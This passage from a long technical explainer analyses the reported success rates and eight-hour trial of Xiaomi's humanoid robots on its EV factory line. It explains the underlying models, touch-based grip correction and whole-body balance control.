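At these rates the robots fail twice as often as the workers, though the gap is only one percentage point. They still do far better than in March, when a failure every 13 minutes would have kept someone at the station almost permanently. The figure of eight failures per shift is only an estimate. If the 98% came from a three-hour test, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 23.

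### What happens after a failure

The least disruptive failure is one that the robot detects and corrects itself. If its fingertip sensors show that a nut is resting on top of the locating pin, the robot can lift the nut and try again, which takes a few seconds. If the robot misses the problem but a sensor in the fixture detects it, the station has to stop until a person straightens the nut.

An undetected failure can cost much more. The tightening equipment might damage the casting by driving in a crooked nut. If the nut is missing, the mistake might go unnoticed until someone in another workshop tries to fit a bolt, when the casting is already part of a car body.

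If an automatic check caught 19 out of every 20 bad placements, about nine a week would still get through at the March rate and about two at the July rate, assuming one shift a day, five days a week. Xiaomi has not said what checks it uses at the nut station or how well they work.

The number of failures left for people also depends on whether the 98% includes the robot's own corrections. If it counts only first attempts, and the robot can fix three-quarters of its mistakes in time, a person would have to deal with about two of the eight failures per shift. If it includes corrections, a person would have to deal with all eight.

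A correction also has to fit within the cycle. If loading the nuts normally takes 60 seconds and each retry takes 10, the robot has time for one retry but not two. The robot's normal speed therefore affects its reliability, even when it is fast enough to keep up with the line.

### Is the robot "slower than the factory"?

Some commentators criticised the robots' speed in March, but their comparison was mistaken. RoboHorizon's *Xiaomi Robot Hits 90% Success Rate* notes that the robots had 76 seconds for one task, while the plant can produce an entire car in that time, and concludes that they need to get "a whole lot faster".

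A car leaves the line every 76 seconds because many stations work at the same time, each on a different car. If a line had 200 stations, each car would spend more than four hours on it, but the plant would still finish one every 76 seconds. On a paced line, every station has the same cycle time, so a station keeps up if it finishes its work within 76 seconds. A station that finishes in 40 seconds is idle for the other 36.

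Supercar Blondie's *Xiaomi's humanoid robot has just completed complex EV assembly task* quotes Lu Weibing as saying that both robots kept pace with the line, which is the right comparison. Internet Info Agency describes the 76-second limit as a production requirement that the robots met, so they may have finished sooner.

A better complaint would compare the robots with workers. Xiaomi uses two robots for this job alone. If one person could load both sides in 30 seconds, they could also do other jobs in the same cycle. Xiaomi has not published how long a worker takes.

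### How a buffer protects the line

Extra speed is useful when something goes wrong. Factories often keep a buffer, a small stock of finished parts between one station and the next. If the first station stops, the next can keep working from the buffer. At Xiaomi's pace, it would use fewer than two parts during a two-minute stop, so even a small buffer would be enough.

The station then has to refill the buffer by working faster than the line. Suppose the robots take 70 seconds per cycle, 6 seconds less than the line, and each failure stops them for two minutes. At a 98% success rate, they gain about 300 seconds over the 50 cycles between failures and lose 120, so the buffer recovers. At 90.2%, they gain only about 60 seconds between failures, so the buffer shrinks with each failure until it is empty and the line has to wait.

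With these numbers, the station can keep up if it succeeds at least 95% of the time. If the robots need the full 76 seconds, they can never catch up while the line is running, so the buffer would eventually empty even at a 99% success rate.

Xiaomi has not said how many finished castings wait after the nut station. Without any buffer, eight two-minute stops would halt the line for 16 minutes per shift, a loss of about 13 cars. The same calculation gives a loss of about 6 cars at the human success rate and almost 60 at the robots' March rate. Real stops could be much shorter than two minutes, but a damaged casting could take longer to clear.

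### Equipment effectiveness

Factories often combine stops, speed and mistakes into one measure, called overall equipment effectiveness (OEE):

$$\text{OEE} = \text{availability} \times \text{performance} \times \text{quality}$$

Availability is the share of planned working time when the equipment is running. Performance is the equipment's actual speed while running, as a share of its intended speed. Quality is the share of parts that come out right the first time.

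Seiichi Nakajima, the Japanese engineer who introduced overall equipment effectiveness (OEE), set targets of 90% for availability, 95% for performance and 99% for quality. Multiplying these gives an OEE of about 85%, which manufacturers still widely use as a benchmark for conventional machinery.

Xiaomi's 98% success rate is closest to the quality figure and is one point below Nakajima's target. If the robots met his other two targets, their OEE would be about 84%. If they stood idle for half the shift, it would be at most 49%, even with the same success rate. Xiaomi has published neither availability nor performance for the nut station, so outsiders cannot calculate the station's OEE.

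Availability depends on how often the equipment stops and how long each stop lasts:

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{mean time between failures}}{\text{mean time between failures} + \text{mean time to repair}}$$

If every failed loading caused a two-minute stop, the robots would run for an average of 63 minutes between stops at a 98% success rate. Their availability would be about 97%, well above Nakajima's target.

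That is a respectable result for one station, but the losses add up along a line. If 20 such stations stood in a row with no buffers and stopped at random, all 20 would be running at the same time for only a little over half the shift. Each robot would therefore need to be more reliable than in the current trial for Lei Jun's plan to put large numbers of humanoids in Xiaomi's factories to work.

The 63 minutes is probably not the mean time between failures that Lei's team was tracking in March, because that term normally covers only breakdowns. A dropped nut is a failed operation but not a breakdown, because the robot can pick up another.

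Makers of conventional industrial arms commonly advertise tens of thousands of hours between breakdowns. Those figures count only failures of the arm itself, not dropped parts or jammed feeders. A fair comparison would use the breakdown rate of the humanoid's own joints, hands and computers, which Xiaomi has not given.

### How reliable would it have to be?

Lei's standard of 10,000 consecutive successes is far stricter than a 98% success rate. At the line's fastest pace, 10,000 cycles take 211 hours, or about 26 eight-hour shifts. A robot with a 98% success rate would fail about 200 times in that period. On average, it would work for about an hour, completing 49 cycles, before its first failure.

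To have a 50% chance of 10,000 successes in a row, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.993%, or roughly one failure in every 14,000 cycles.

Human workers don't meet this standard either. Xiaomi's statement implies that they succeed 99% of the time, which would mean about 100 failures in 10,000 operations. Car plants cope by checking the work and correcting mistakes before the parts move on. Lei's standard makes more sense for the parts that leave the station than for each movement of a robot or worker. To let through no more than one bad casting in 10,000, a station with 98% reliable robots would have to catch 199 out of every 200 failures. A good sensor on the locating pin might catch that many, but the line would still need someone or something to fix them.

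RoboHorizon says a production-ready system needs a success rate of 99.9% or more. That would mean about two failures a week at Xiaomi's nut station, which seems a sensible target. But the article doesn't attribute the figure to an engineer or a manufacturer. No single percentage could suit every station either, because a failure that a robot can fix in five seconds matters much less than one that ruins a casting.

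In a press release carried by AAP, an Australian news agency, the Chinese humanoid robot maker AgiBot reports a success rate of over 99.9% for its G2 robot. The robot takes 19 to 20 seconds per operation. AgiBot also reports more than 140 hours of cumulative continuous operation, with less than 4% of the time lost to stoppages.

AgiBot is promoting a product, so its figures need the same caution as Xiaomi's, but they show why cycle time matters when comparing success rates. At 99.9%, a robot with a 20-second cycle fails about once every five and a half hours, while one with a 76-second cycle fails about once every 21 hours. AgiBot's downtime figure also implies an availability above 96%. Xiaomi has published no equivalent.

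The trade press has mostly asked for better information without setting a numerical threshold. Humanoid Guide says that for industrial adoption, the robots must keep to the line's pace over time and have an acceptable defect rate. eWeek's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock*, written after Xiaomi's first report on the trial, lists more practical questions: how often operators step in, how many hours the robots run per shift, how many cycles they complete and what they do with a misaligned part. It also asks whether they still perform well when the lighting changes, the parts vary slightly or the robots begin to wear.

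### The eight-hour trial of November 2026

Xiaomi has answered some of those questions, although for a different job. On 3 November, the opening day of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, eastern China, it announced that its humanoids had attempted an eight-hour shift for the first time. They sorted console side panels in the final assembly shop and, according to Xiaomi, met the station's needs for the full day. *小米机器人首次挑战8小时稳定作业 机器人应用加速落地* (中财网, 2026) reports that Lei also posted the news.

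The fullest account, which 凤凰网科技 published two days later, is friendly in tone but detailed. Two full-size humanoids worked side by side. Their scheduling software was linked to the automated carts and the factory's production system, so when a batch was complete, the loaded cart drove away and an empty one replaced it without anyone scanning a code or pressing a button.

The two humanoids did the sorting, freed jammed panels, and tried again when a hand failed to pick up a panel. A third robot cleared away fallen panels. Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, describes it as a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base. The station needed this third robot to get through the shift without human help.

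They also had to recharge. When one robot's battery ran low, it left the station for a charging post while the other kept working, according to 凤凰网科技. Maxam, citing a post on the Japanese blogging platform note, puts the two charging stops at 3 hours 2 minutes and 6 hours 3 minutes. The March trial at the nut station lasted three hours, so it may not have required recharging.

If one robot could do all the work while the other charged, the pair must have had a lot of spare time for the rest of the shift. Otherwise, the assembly line must have drawn on panels already in the racks. Neither account gives the charging time or mentions whether the station slowed down.

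The safety staff reportedly never had to step in. That would be a clear advance on July, when Parolari wrote that human intervention was still necessary. But someone could have helped through the remote takeover link, and it's unclear from the accounts of the November shift whether anyone did. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) mentions doubts about how autonomous the robots in the video really are.

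The video can't resolve those doubts because it is sped up. At its fastest, 100 times normal speed, a ten-second correction lasts a tenth of a second on screen.

Xiaomi published neither a panel count nor a success rate for the shift, according to Maxam, who cites the electric-vehicle site Electrek. A count should have been easy to provide, since the factory's own software tracked the work. AgiBot gave one for a livestreamed trial in 2025, when its robots moved more than 800 boxes per shift, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). That number is hard to interpret because the article describes a three-hour broadcast that included two full shifts, which leaves unclear how much time the count covers.

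The likely workload at Xiaomi's station gives a rough idea of the missing numbers. If the line ran at its fastest pace for eight hours and each car needed two side panels, the robots would have handled about 758 panels. At July's 90% success rate, about 76 attempts would have failed, or roughly one every six minutes. If nobody helped, the robots must have either improved a great deal since July or dealt with most of their failures themselves. Either would be valuable, but the published information doesn't show which happened.

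Xiaomi described the trial as an "initial" validation of the robots' ability to work on a production line, according to Gasgoo. Zhou Ershuang, an analyst at Soochow Securities, was less cautious. 中财网 quotes Zhou as expecting a turning point in the industry as humanoids move from their first industrial uses to wider production. The trial covered one shift at one station, so it provides little support for a forecast about the whole industry.

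### What a full shift adds

A success rate shows how often an operation fails, but to get through a full shift, a station also has to keep working after failures. A robot could score 98% in a short test and still be useless in a factory if each failure left it stuck until an engineer restarted it. Another robot might fail 10% of the time and still get through the shift by retrying, if it had enough time.

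A longer run also exposes problems that a success rate based on separate attempts doesn't measure. Over time, motors get warm, grips wear, and small errors in a robot's estimate of its own position can grow. The robot has to leave its station to charge and then find its place again. The carts have to arrive on time for hours, and fallen panels have to be picked up during the run.

Rare faults are another reason to run longer tests. If a fault occurs once every eight hours on average, about two-thirds of three-hour tests will miss it, compared with a little more than a third of eight-hour tests.

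Even so, one successful shift is weak evidence of long-term reliability. Robots that needed a person once every 2 hours 40 minutes on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing an eight-hour shift without help. To show with 95% confidence that its robots could average 100 hours between interventions, Xiaomi would need about 300 hours of operation without one, or more than 37 shifts.

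It would also help to know how many attempts Xiaomi made, since a run that succeeded on the first attempt would be more impressive than the best of ten. The company called this the first time its robots had taken on an eight-hour shift, which could mean either that the published run was the first attempt or that Xiaomi had begun eight-hour trials and chose a successful one to show.

### Does the result apply to the nut station?

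The November trial does not show that the robots could load nuts for eight hours. The rise from 90.2% to 98% was at the nut station, but Maxam lists it directly below the full shift as a success rate for "the robot tasks", so readers could think the robots sorted panels with 98% success. The last published rate for panels was 90%, in July.

The panel job probably leaves more room for delays than the nut job. The robots fill racks for later use, so a loaded rack can act as a buffer between them and the assembly line. They can spend extra time freeing one panel if they make it up on the next few. At the nut station, the tightening equipment needs nuts every cycle, so a slow correction can delay the whole station unless there are spare castings further along.

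Mistakes are also easier to spot with panels than with nuts. A camera can see a long panel sticking out of its slot, and so can the worker who later takes it from the rack. A nut that sits slightly crooked on its pin may look almost right, and the next machine could start tightening it within seconds. The nut station therefore depends more on accurate detection, which the panel trial hardly tested.

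The robots may even have used different hands. 凤凰网科技 mentions suction cups slipping during the November shift, which suggests that suction helped hold the panels. If so, the trial provides little evidence of how well the robots' fingers would withstand eight hours of picking up small metal parts. The robots may also have changed, because Xiaomi described the November machines as its latest generation.

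Some of the November result should carry over to nut loading. A robot that can walk to a charger and return to its place could do so at either station, and the links to the factory's software would be useful at both. But Xiaomi has not reported a full shift of nut loading, and its longest reported run is still the three-hour trial in March.

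## How does the robot see, feel and move?

Xiaomi described the robots' control system in March, alongside the 90.2% result. A large neural network takes in camera images and outputs movements for the arms and hands. A smaller network, TacRefineNet, uses touch sensors in the fingertips to correct the grip. A whole-body controller turns the movements into commands for the joints and keeps the robot upright. Xiaomi has published papers on both networks, but neither paper includes a test at the nut station. Xiaomi has described the controller only briefly.

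In Xiaomi's laboratory, the large network took 80 milliseconds to work out the robot's next movements, while the company says the balance calculation takes less than one millisecond. A tipping robot can't wait for the slower calculation, so a faster controller has to handle balance.

### The model that chooses the movements

The large network is Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the vision-language-action model (VLA) that Lei Jun named in March. It has 4.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Cai, Guo and colleagues built it from two networks (*Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, 2026).

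The larger one is a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained on pictures and text. It takes the current camera images and a written instruction, and passes its internal results to a diffusion transformer, a network that generates movements by gradually refining random numbers. The diffusion transformer also receives the measured positions of the robot's joints (proprioception).

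The model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements predicted all at once. In the experiments on real robots, each chunk had 30 steps and covered one second.

Cai and colleagues trained the model on about 200 million timesteps of robot movement, partly from public datasets. The rest came from people steering robots by remote control through 338 hours of taking Lego apart and 400 hours of folding towels. Xiaomi has given no equivalent figure for the nuts, but it says that adding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) reduced its need for remote-control data, according to ChinaEVHome.

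The team also mixed in one image-and-text example for every six robot examples, so that the vision-language model would keep its existing abilities. Without the image-and-text examples, the finished model scored zero on all ten tests of general image and language understanding. With them, it stayed fairly close to the original Qwen model on most of the tests. Keeping these abilities probably matters more for a general-purpose robot than for one at the nut station, where the instruction can stay the same all day.

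### How random numbers become a movement

The robot usually has more than one good way to move. If the people steering it sometimes brought a nut in from the left and sometimes from the right, a network that learned the average would aim between the two and might hit the pin.

Cai and colleagues dealt with this in two stages. They first trained the vision-language model to predict several candidate chunks at once, and corrected only the candidate closest to the human demonstration, so the others could remain different. They then froze the vision-language model and trained the diffusion transformer with a method called flow matching.

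Flow matching takes a demonstrated chunk, *a*, and mixes it with random noise, *ε*:

$$\tilde{a}^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\epsilon$$

The number *τ* sets the proportions. At 0 the mixture is pure noise, and close to 1 it is almost the demonstrated movement. The network receives the mixture and has to predict the velocity, which is the direction and distance from the noise to the demonstration. Training reduces this loss:

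$$L(\theta) = \left\lVert v_\theta(o_t, l, s_t, \tilde{a}^{\tau}, \tau) - u(\tilde{a}^{\tau}, a, \tau) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here *v* is the velocity that the network, with parameters *θ*, predicts from the camera images *o*, the instruction *l*, the joint positions *s*, the mixture and *τ*. The correct velocity *u* is *a* − *ε*, because the mixture follows a straight line from the noise to the demonstration. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted velocity and the correct one.

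For example, suppose the demonstrated value for one joint is 0.5 and the noise is −1. The correct velocity is the difference between them, 1.5. At *τ* = 0.6 the mixture is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−1), or −0.1, and the network should still predict 1.5 from that value.

On the real robot, the model has no demonstration to aim for. It starts from fresh noise and takes five steps, each a fifth of the way, predicting a velocity before each one. In the example, perfect predictions would take the value from −1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.3. The model does this for every number in the chunk at once. Different noise can lead to the approach from the left or the right, but a well-trained model should rarely end up between them.

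### Moving while the model calculates

The 80-millisecond delay is for an Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card. The simplest way to deal with the delay is synchronous execution, in which the robot stops and waits for each new chunk. Ten steps take a third of a second, so if the robot waited 80 milliseconds after every ten steps, it would stand still for almost a fifth of the time.

With asynchronous execution, the robot carries on with the old chunk while the model calculates the new one. The new chunk then has to continue from where the arm will be when the calculation ends. At 30 steps a second, the delay lasts:

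$$0.080 \times 30 = 2.4 \text{ steps}$$

The robot can't change chunks partway through a step, so at least three whole steps have to cover the time the model spends calculating the new chunk. These steps are committed, so the robot will carry them out whatever the model calculates. The model receives them as a prefix to the new chunk and generates only the steps that follow.

Suppose the model starts calculating a new chunk when the robot reaches step 11 of the old one. The robot performs steps 11, 12 and 13, which takes 100 milliseconds, and then switches to the fourth step of the new chunk. The new chunk is ready after 80 milliseconds, 20 milliseconds before the robot needs it.

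In training, Cai and colleagues varied the prefix from zero to six steps, so the model should handle delays of up to 200 milliseconds. That would be useful if a robot had to carry a slower computer. Xiaomi hasn't said what computer the factory robots use or whether they move asynchronously.

Asynchronous execution makes the motion smoother, but the robot still acts on old images. In the example, it begins step 13 of the old chunk 0.4 seconds after the cameras took the images used to calculate that chunk. A magnet could easily pull a nut crooked in less time. The model would detect this only when it calculated a later chunk, so the robot also needs a faster response to contact.

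### The copying shortcut

The prefix can lead the network to rely too little on the camera images. An arm that is moving left is usually still moving left a thirtieth of a second later, so a network that knows the last few actions can predict the next ones quite well by continuing them. This works in training, where the demonstrations are mostly smooth, but on a real robot the hand could keep moving towards the pin after the nut has slipped.

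Cai and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the attention mask. A transformer uses attention to calculate one part of a sequence from information in other parts, and the mask determines which parts it can use. With the usual causal mask, the model can use all the earlier actions in the chunk, including the committed prefix, to calculate each action.

Their replacement, the Λ-shaped mask, lets each action use only a limited number of the actions just before it. Every action can still use the images, the instruction and the joint positions. In a grid showing what each action may use, the permitted squares form a vertical strip and a diagonal band, which together look like the Greek letter lambda (Λ).

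With three committed steps and a window of five, for example, steps 4 to 8 could directly use at least part of the prefix, which helps them continue the old movement smoothly. Steps 9 to 30 would have no direct access to it, so the network would have to rely much more on the images to predict them. Some information could still pass from one action to the next through the network's layers, but simple copying would be harder.

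The team also made two smaller changes. It shifted the position numbers of the new actions by ten, which helps the network distinguish them from the prefix. In training, it gave more weight to examples where the model's predictions were far from the demonstration.

### Lego, towels and earphones

The published experiments used a pair of robot arms, each with six degrees of freedom, not a humanoid. The robot had a camera on each wrist and a third for an overall view. In one task it took Lego structures apart and sorted the bricks by colour. In the other it picked towels out of a tray, flattened them, folded them twice and put them aside.

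Cai and colleagues compared their model with π0.5, a leading VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, and with two variants of their own. One paused for each calculation, while the other moved without pausing and used the prefix but lacked the team's measures against copying.

The Lego test covered 30 trials and 417 bricks for each method. Success rates were similar, but the two methods that paused did slightly better. The robots that kept moving reacted less well to what was happening, gripped less precisely, and sometimes shot a brick out of the workspace. Xiaomi's full method still sorted the most bricks per minute.

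It also folded the most towels, at 1.2 a minute compared with about 1 for each of the others. The variant without the anti-copying measures sometimes picked up several layers of towel and then kept repeating the same flinging motion instead of letting go and taking a new grip. Removing the pauses was therefore not enough to make the robot faster. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each method had only two half-hour runs.

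The Lego result is probably more relevant to the nut station, where a small loss of precision can leave a nut crooked. If the cycle leaves enough time, the robot might do better to pause and look again just before it places the nut.

In the paper, the model also averaged 98.7% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Readers could confuse this with the factory result, but it is unrelated to the 98% at the nut station. On SimplerEnv, another set of simulations, the same method averaged between 74.7% and 85.5%, depending on the robot and the test conditions.

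According to BestHub, a site that republishes technical posts, Xiaomi's model put earphones into their case in an April 2026 demonstration, which required sub-millimetre precision and 20 hours of additional training. The team again used asynchronous execution and the Λ-shaped mask. The task is closer to the factory job of placing a nut on a pin than handling a towel is, but it doesn't reproduce the pull of the magnet or three hours of repetition.

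### Correcting the grip by touch

The cameras can guide a hand to an object, but the object may end up a few millimetres out of place or at the wrong angle between the fingers. *TacRefineNet* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is designed to correct these errors by touch alone.

Their robot hand has five fingers and 11 degrees of freedom, but it can control only six of them independently. A person can roll a nut between finger and thumb to straighten it. This hand can't do that reliably, so the robot lets go, moves its wrist and takes hold again. (In October, Xiaomi showed a hand with 21 degrees of freedom.)

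Each fingertip has a grid of 11 by 9 sensing points, 1.1 millimetres apart. Pressure changes the electrical resistance at each point, and the sensor converts this into a number from 0 to 255. The 99 numbers form a greyscale picture of the contact, so the team could process them with networks designed for ordinary images.

Before the robot starts, a person puts the object into the hand in the desired position, and the system stores the resulting touch pattern as the target. The robot then grips the object for itself. The network compares the new pattern with the target and calculates a correction for the wrist:

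$$\Delta x = \pi\left(\{I_i^{\text{current}}, I_i^{\text{target}}\}_{i=1}^{N},\, q\right)$$

The two *I* terms are the current and target touch pictures for each of *N* fingers, and *q* is the position of the hand's joints. The network, *π*, turns these into Δ*x*, which consists of three distances and three rotations. The hand opens, the wrist moves by Δ*x*, and the hand closes again. The robot repeats this until the touch pictures match or it runs out of attempts.

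The network works out the correction directly, without first determining exactly how the object is sitting in the hand. For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested a method that estimates the current grip and the target separately. In simulation with randomly chosen targets, that method succeeded 54.1% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the direct correction. Each of the two estimates contains an error, and the errors can add up.

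All the training took place in simulation, with 156,007 samples from 15 plates, discs and rods. Any two grips on the same object can serve as a start and a target, which would make about 1.6 billion training pairs if each object supplied an equal share of the samples. Because any grip can be a target, the robot can also aim for a new one after a single demonstration, without further training.

The team then tried the network on a real hand, with ten trials per object. The main tests used fixed plates, discs and rods, not factory nuts. In the table, "fixed target" means the robot always aimed for the same grip on an object, and "random target" means the grip changed from trial to trial. A trial succeeded if the wrist ended up within both limits.

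| Allowed error | Familiar objects, fixed target | Familiar objects, random target | New objects, fixed target | New objects, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm and 10° | 80.7% | 59.3% | 36.7% | 13.3% |
| 10 mm and 5° | 61.3% | 44.7% | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| 5 mm and 5° | 26.0% | 22.0% | 11.7% | 5.0% |

After five corrections, the mean errors on familiar objects were about 5.2 millimetres and 3.5 degrees. Most of the improvement came from the first correction.

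These results show that touch alone can improve a poor grip, but not that it can seat a nut. An error of 5.2 millimetres is about a quarter of the width of a two-centimetre nut, which would probably be far too much for a splined hole and its pin. The simulated robot did much better, with 97.2% of fixed-target trials inside the tightest limits. Wang and colleagues attribute the real robot's worse performance to sensor noise, imprecise movement and differences between real and simulated touch.

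An earlier version of the paper reports a best result of 1.1 millimetres after ten corrections, using a network also trained on some real data. Xiaomi could have reached similar precision at the station by training on the actual nuts, but it has released no measurements of precision there. Xiaomi Tech's post about the method, *TacRefineNet*, refers to "various automotive-factory parts", a broader description than the plates, discs and rods in the paper.

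The nut's shape could also be a problem. Among the familiar shapes with a fixed target, discs had the lowest success rate, at 70%, because a round object feels much the same however far it has turned. A sleeve-shaped nut is also round on the outside. The robot's fingertips could detect that the nut is tilted or off centre, but probably not much about the angle of the ridges inside, which have to line up with the pin. The robot may have to find that angle with its cameras, or by turning the nut against the pin until it drops into place.

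Letting go of a loose nut is also awkward because it would fall if the hand opened in mid-air, whereas the plates, discs and rods stayed put. The loop would make most sense at the feeder, while something still holds the nut, or at the pin, where the magnet might keep it from falling.

Wang and colleagues tested how much each part of the system contributes. Without touch, simulated success within 10 millimetres and 10 degrees fell from 83.7% to 0.1%. The system has no cameras, so this drop is unsurprising and doesn't show how much touch adds to a robot that has them. The success rate was 67.4% with two fingers and 82.4% with three, almost as high as with all five. A robot may therefore lose little by using only three fingers to pick up something as small as a nut.

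### Keeping the robot upright

The whole-body controller coordinates the legs, torso and arms. It has to do this even when the robot stands still, because stretching out an arm shifts the centre of mass, and a part that catches on something pushes back on the robot.

Xiaomi uses two kinds of controller. One calculates the best movement from a mathematical model of the robot, by solving what mathematicians call a quadratic program:

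$$\min_x \; \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x + g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b$$

In controllers of this kind, *x* typically contains the joint accelerations and the forces at the feet. The expression on the left measures how far the movement departs from what the robot is supposed to do. The condition on the right contains the physical limits, such as that each motor has limited strength and that a foot can push on the floor but not pull on it.

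Xiaomi's controller has four levels of priority, which Xiaomi Tech lists as balance, safety, the task, and other measures of performance. The priorities are strict, so the robot can't give up any balance to reach farther. If a panel is too far away, the hand should stop short of it. If the controller instead only gave balance a large weight, a big enough error in the task could outweigh it.

The controller enforces this order with null-space projection, which restricts each task to combinations of joint movements that don't affect the goals above it. Suppose leaning forward one degree at the hip moves the robot's centre of mass forward by 2 millimetres, and raising an arm one degree moves it forward by 1 millimetre. If the robot raises the arm 20 degrees and leans back 10, the effects cancel out. That combination lies in the null space of the balance goal, so the robot can use it to reach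 for something.

For small movements, the general form is:

$$\dot{q} = J^{+}\dot{x} + (I - J^{+}J)z$$

Here *q̇* stands for the joint speeds and *ẋ* for the motion the higher goal requires. The matrix *J* describes how the joints affect that goal, and its pseudoinverse, *J*⁺, converts the required motion into joint speeds. The vector *z* is the movement needed for the lower goal. Multiplying it by *I* − *J*⁺*J*, where *I* is the identity matrix, removes any part that would disturb the higher goal.

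Xiaomi says each solution takes less than a millisecond. Each step of the action model lasts about 33 milliseconds, so the controller could recalculate more than 30 times within one step and respond to a push long before the next chunk was ready.

This way of ordering goals is well established. For example, *Whole-Body Control Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a control system for a humanoid whose heavy arms and legs strongly affect the rest of its body when they move. The system predicts these effects a short time ahead, then solves a series of quadratic programs in order of priority.

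Calculated control depends on an accurate mathematical model, so it works less well when a foot slips or a joint has more friction than expected. Xiaomi's other controller is a neural network that learned to keep the robot balanced through reinforcement learning, in a simulator running many robots at once. Xiaomi Tech says the training included billions of random disturbances and failures, while Humanoid Guide says hundreds of millions. The difference may be a translation error, because Chinese has a single word for a hundred million.

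Xiaomi says the network worked on the real robot without further training. Lin, Qiao and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *HWC-Loco*, training a humanoid walking controller explicitly to recover from dangerous situations. They warn that an overly cautious controller can prevent a robot from doing its job. A factory robot that kept stepping back from its station to steady itself would stay on its feet but miss its cycle time.

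Xiaomi's diagram of the system includes a module for selecting a controller, which suggests the robot switches between the two. The company hasn't explained when the robot switches or reported how many times it has fallen or nearly fallen.

### From the laboratory to the nut station

The published papers don't describe how these parts connect. Xiaomi says the factory robots combine touch with head and wrist cameras, but the version of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 that Cai and colleagues describe has no touch input. TacRefineNet uses no cameras, and Wang and colleagues list combining touch with vision as future work.

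The robot could run the networks in turn, using Xiaomi-Robotics-0 to bring the hand to the nut and then TacRefineNet to correct the grip, or Xiaomi could have fed the touch pictures directly into a modified version of the large model. Xiaomi Tech says the combined sensing supports planning and provides the rewards for reinforcement learning, so the robot may also use touch to judge whether an attempt has succeeded.

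Xiaomi must also have adapted the large model to a different body, since the humanoid has legs and many more joints than the laboratory arms. Xiaomi Tech credits a "unified action-space design", a common format for movements that lets one model learn from several kinds of robot. That would make the transfer easier, but the model would still need training with the humanoid's hands and cameras.

Other researchers can't reproduce the factory system from what Xiaomi has released. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Xiaomi Robotics, the company's robot team, offers the general pre-trained version of the model and five versions for simulated benchmarks, but none for the nut station. Another laboratory could build a nut-loading robot from the pre-trained version, but it would have to collect its own data and add the touch sensing.

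It is also unclear whether the robots still used Xiaomi-Robotics-0 when they reached 98%. Two days after the July announcement, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presented the model's successor, which was trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot movement. In November, 凤凰网科技 and Gasgoo linked the new model to a trial in which a robot tidied rooms in a Xiaomi staff apartment building, but neither report named the model that ran the robots in the car factory.

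## What could have raised the rate from 90.2% to 98%?

Xiaomi has not explained the rise or published anything that shows how much of it came from better training, better hardware or an easier station. The most likely explanation is a series of small improvements, because the robots had four months to practise while the engineers worked on the most common failures.

The size of the rise also suggests more than one cause. In 1,000 operations, the robots would have failed 98 times at the March rate and 20 times at the July rate, a drop of about four-fifths. If half of the March failures came from nuts sticking crooked on the locating pin, eliminating that problem alone would have raised the success rate to only 95.1%.

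### What Xiaomi has disclosed

Judging by 凤凰网科技's report, neither Lei Jun's July post nor the company's statement explained how the robots had improved. The most specific explanation that week came from 钟, who credited better perception, control and decision-making, based on production-line data. In this account, the robots had become better at locating parts and adjusting their grip. That is plausible, but the article doesn't attribute it to Xiaomi or support it with measurements.

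Clubic links the 98% rate to reinforcement learning and to combining sight and touch. Xiaomi was already using both in March, when Internet Info Agency listed them in its report of the 90.2% result. Xiaomi may have improved them since.

### Data from the station

Every attempt at the station can become training data. If the robots had worked one eight-hour shift each working day for four months, they would have completed more than 30,000 cycles. Xiaomi hasn't said how often they worked or how many attempts it used for training. It may have started collecting this data before March, since 钟 dates the first trials on the line to 2025.

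Xiaomi has disclosed the size of one factory dataset. To train its new robot hand, the company recorded and analysed 1,827 of the 2,579 standard work procedures in 16 sections of the final assembly shop, 凤凰网科技 reported in November. The dataset probably doesn't cover the nut station, which is in the die-casting workshop.

### Touch and recovery

Better use of touch could have prevented many failures. *GraspTune* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much touch adds to grasps planned by a computer from camera images. The robot arm had a sensor on each of two fingertips. If one finger touched the object first, or the pressure was uneven, a network shifted the gripper slightly before it closed. A trial succeeded if the robot lifted the object and held it for three seconds.

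In more than 1,000 trials on the real robot, the success rate rose from 71.0% to 84.3%, so touch prevented nearly half of the failures. The network learned its corrections entirely in simulation, from 400 demonstrations followed by trial and error. A similar correction could help Xiaomi's robots pick up a nut, but the experiment didn't test placing an object on a pin.

The robots may also have become better at correcting bad placements. If they still got only 90.2% of placements right at the first attempt but corrected four out of five mistakes, they would reach 98%. Xiaomi's pictures from March show that the robots could already make some corrections, so this explanation depends on how much they improved.

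The skill the robots use to free a jammed console panel would also help with a nut caught on its pin, but 辛 describes it only for the panels.

### Hardware and the station

Xiaomi may have changed robots during the trial, but it hasn't confirmed which models it used. Its new robot hand is a less likely explanation, because the company didn't show it until October. Smaller changes that companies rarely announce, such as new fingertip pads or better-calibrated cameras, could have mattered more.

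Engineers could also have made the job easier by changing the equipment. A weaker magnet would pull less on an off-centre nut, and a tapered pin would guide the nut into place. No source reports such a change, but factories often adjust their equipment, and even a small adjustment could have had a large effect.

Suppose a nut goes on whenever its sideways error is within a fixed limit, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. The limit is then 1.65 standard deviations at a 90.2% success rate and 2.33 at 98%. The robot could reach 98% by reducing its typical error by 29%. Alternatively, engineers could raise the limit by 41%, perhaps with a pin that accepts a nut 1.4 millimetres off centre instead of 1 millimetre. Of the two changes, only reducing the robot's error would also make it more useful at another station.

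### How trial and error improves on imitation

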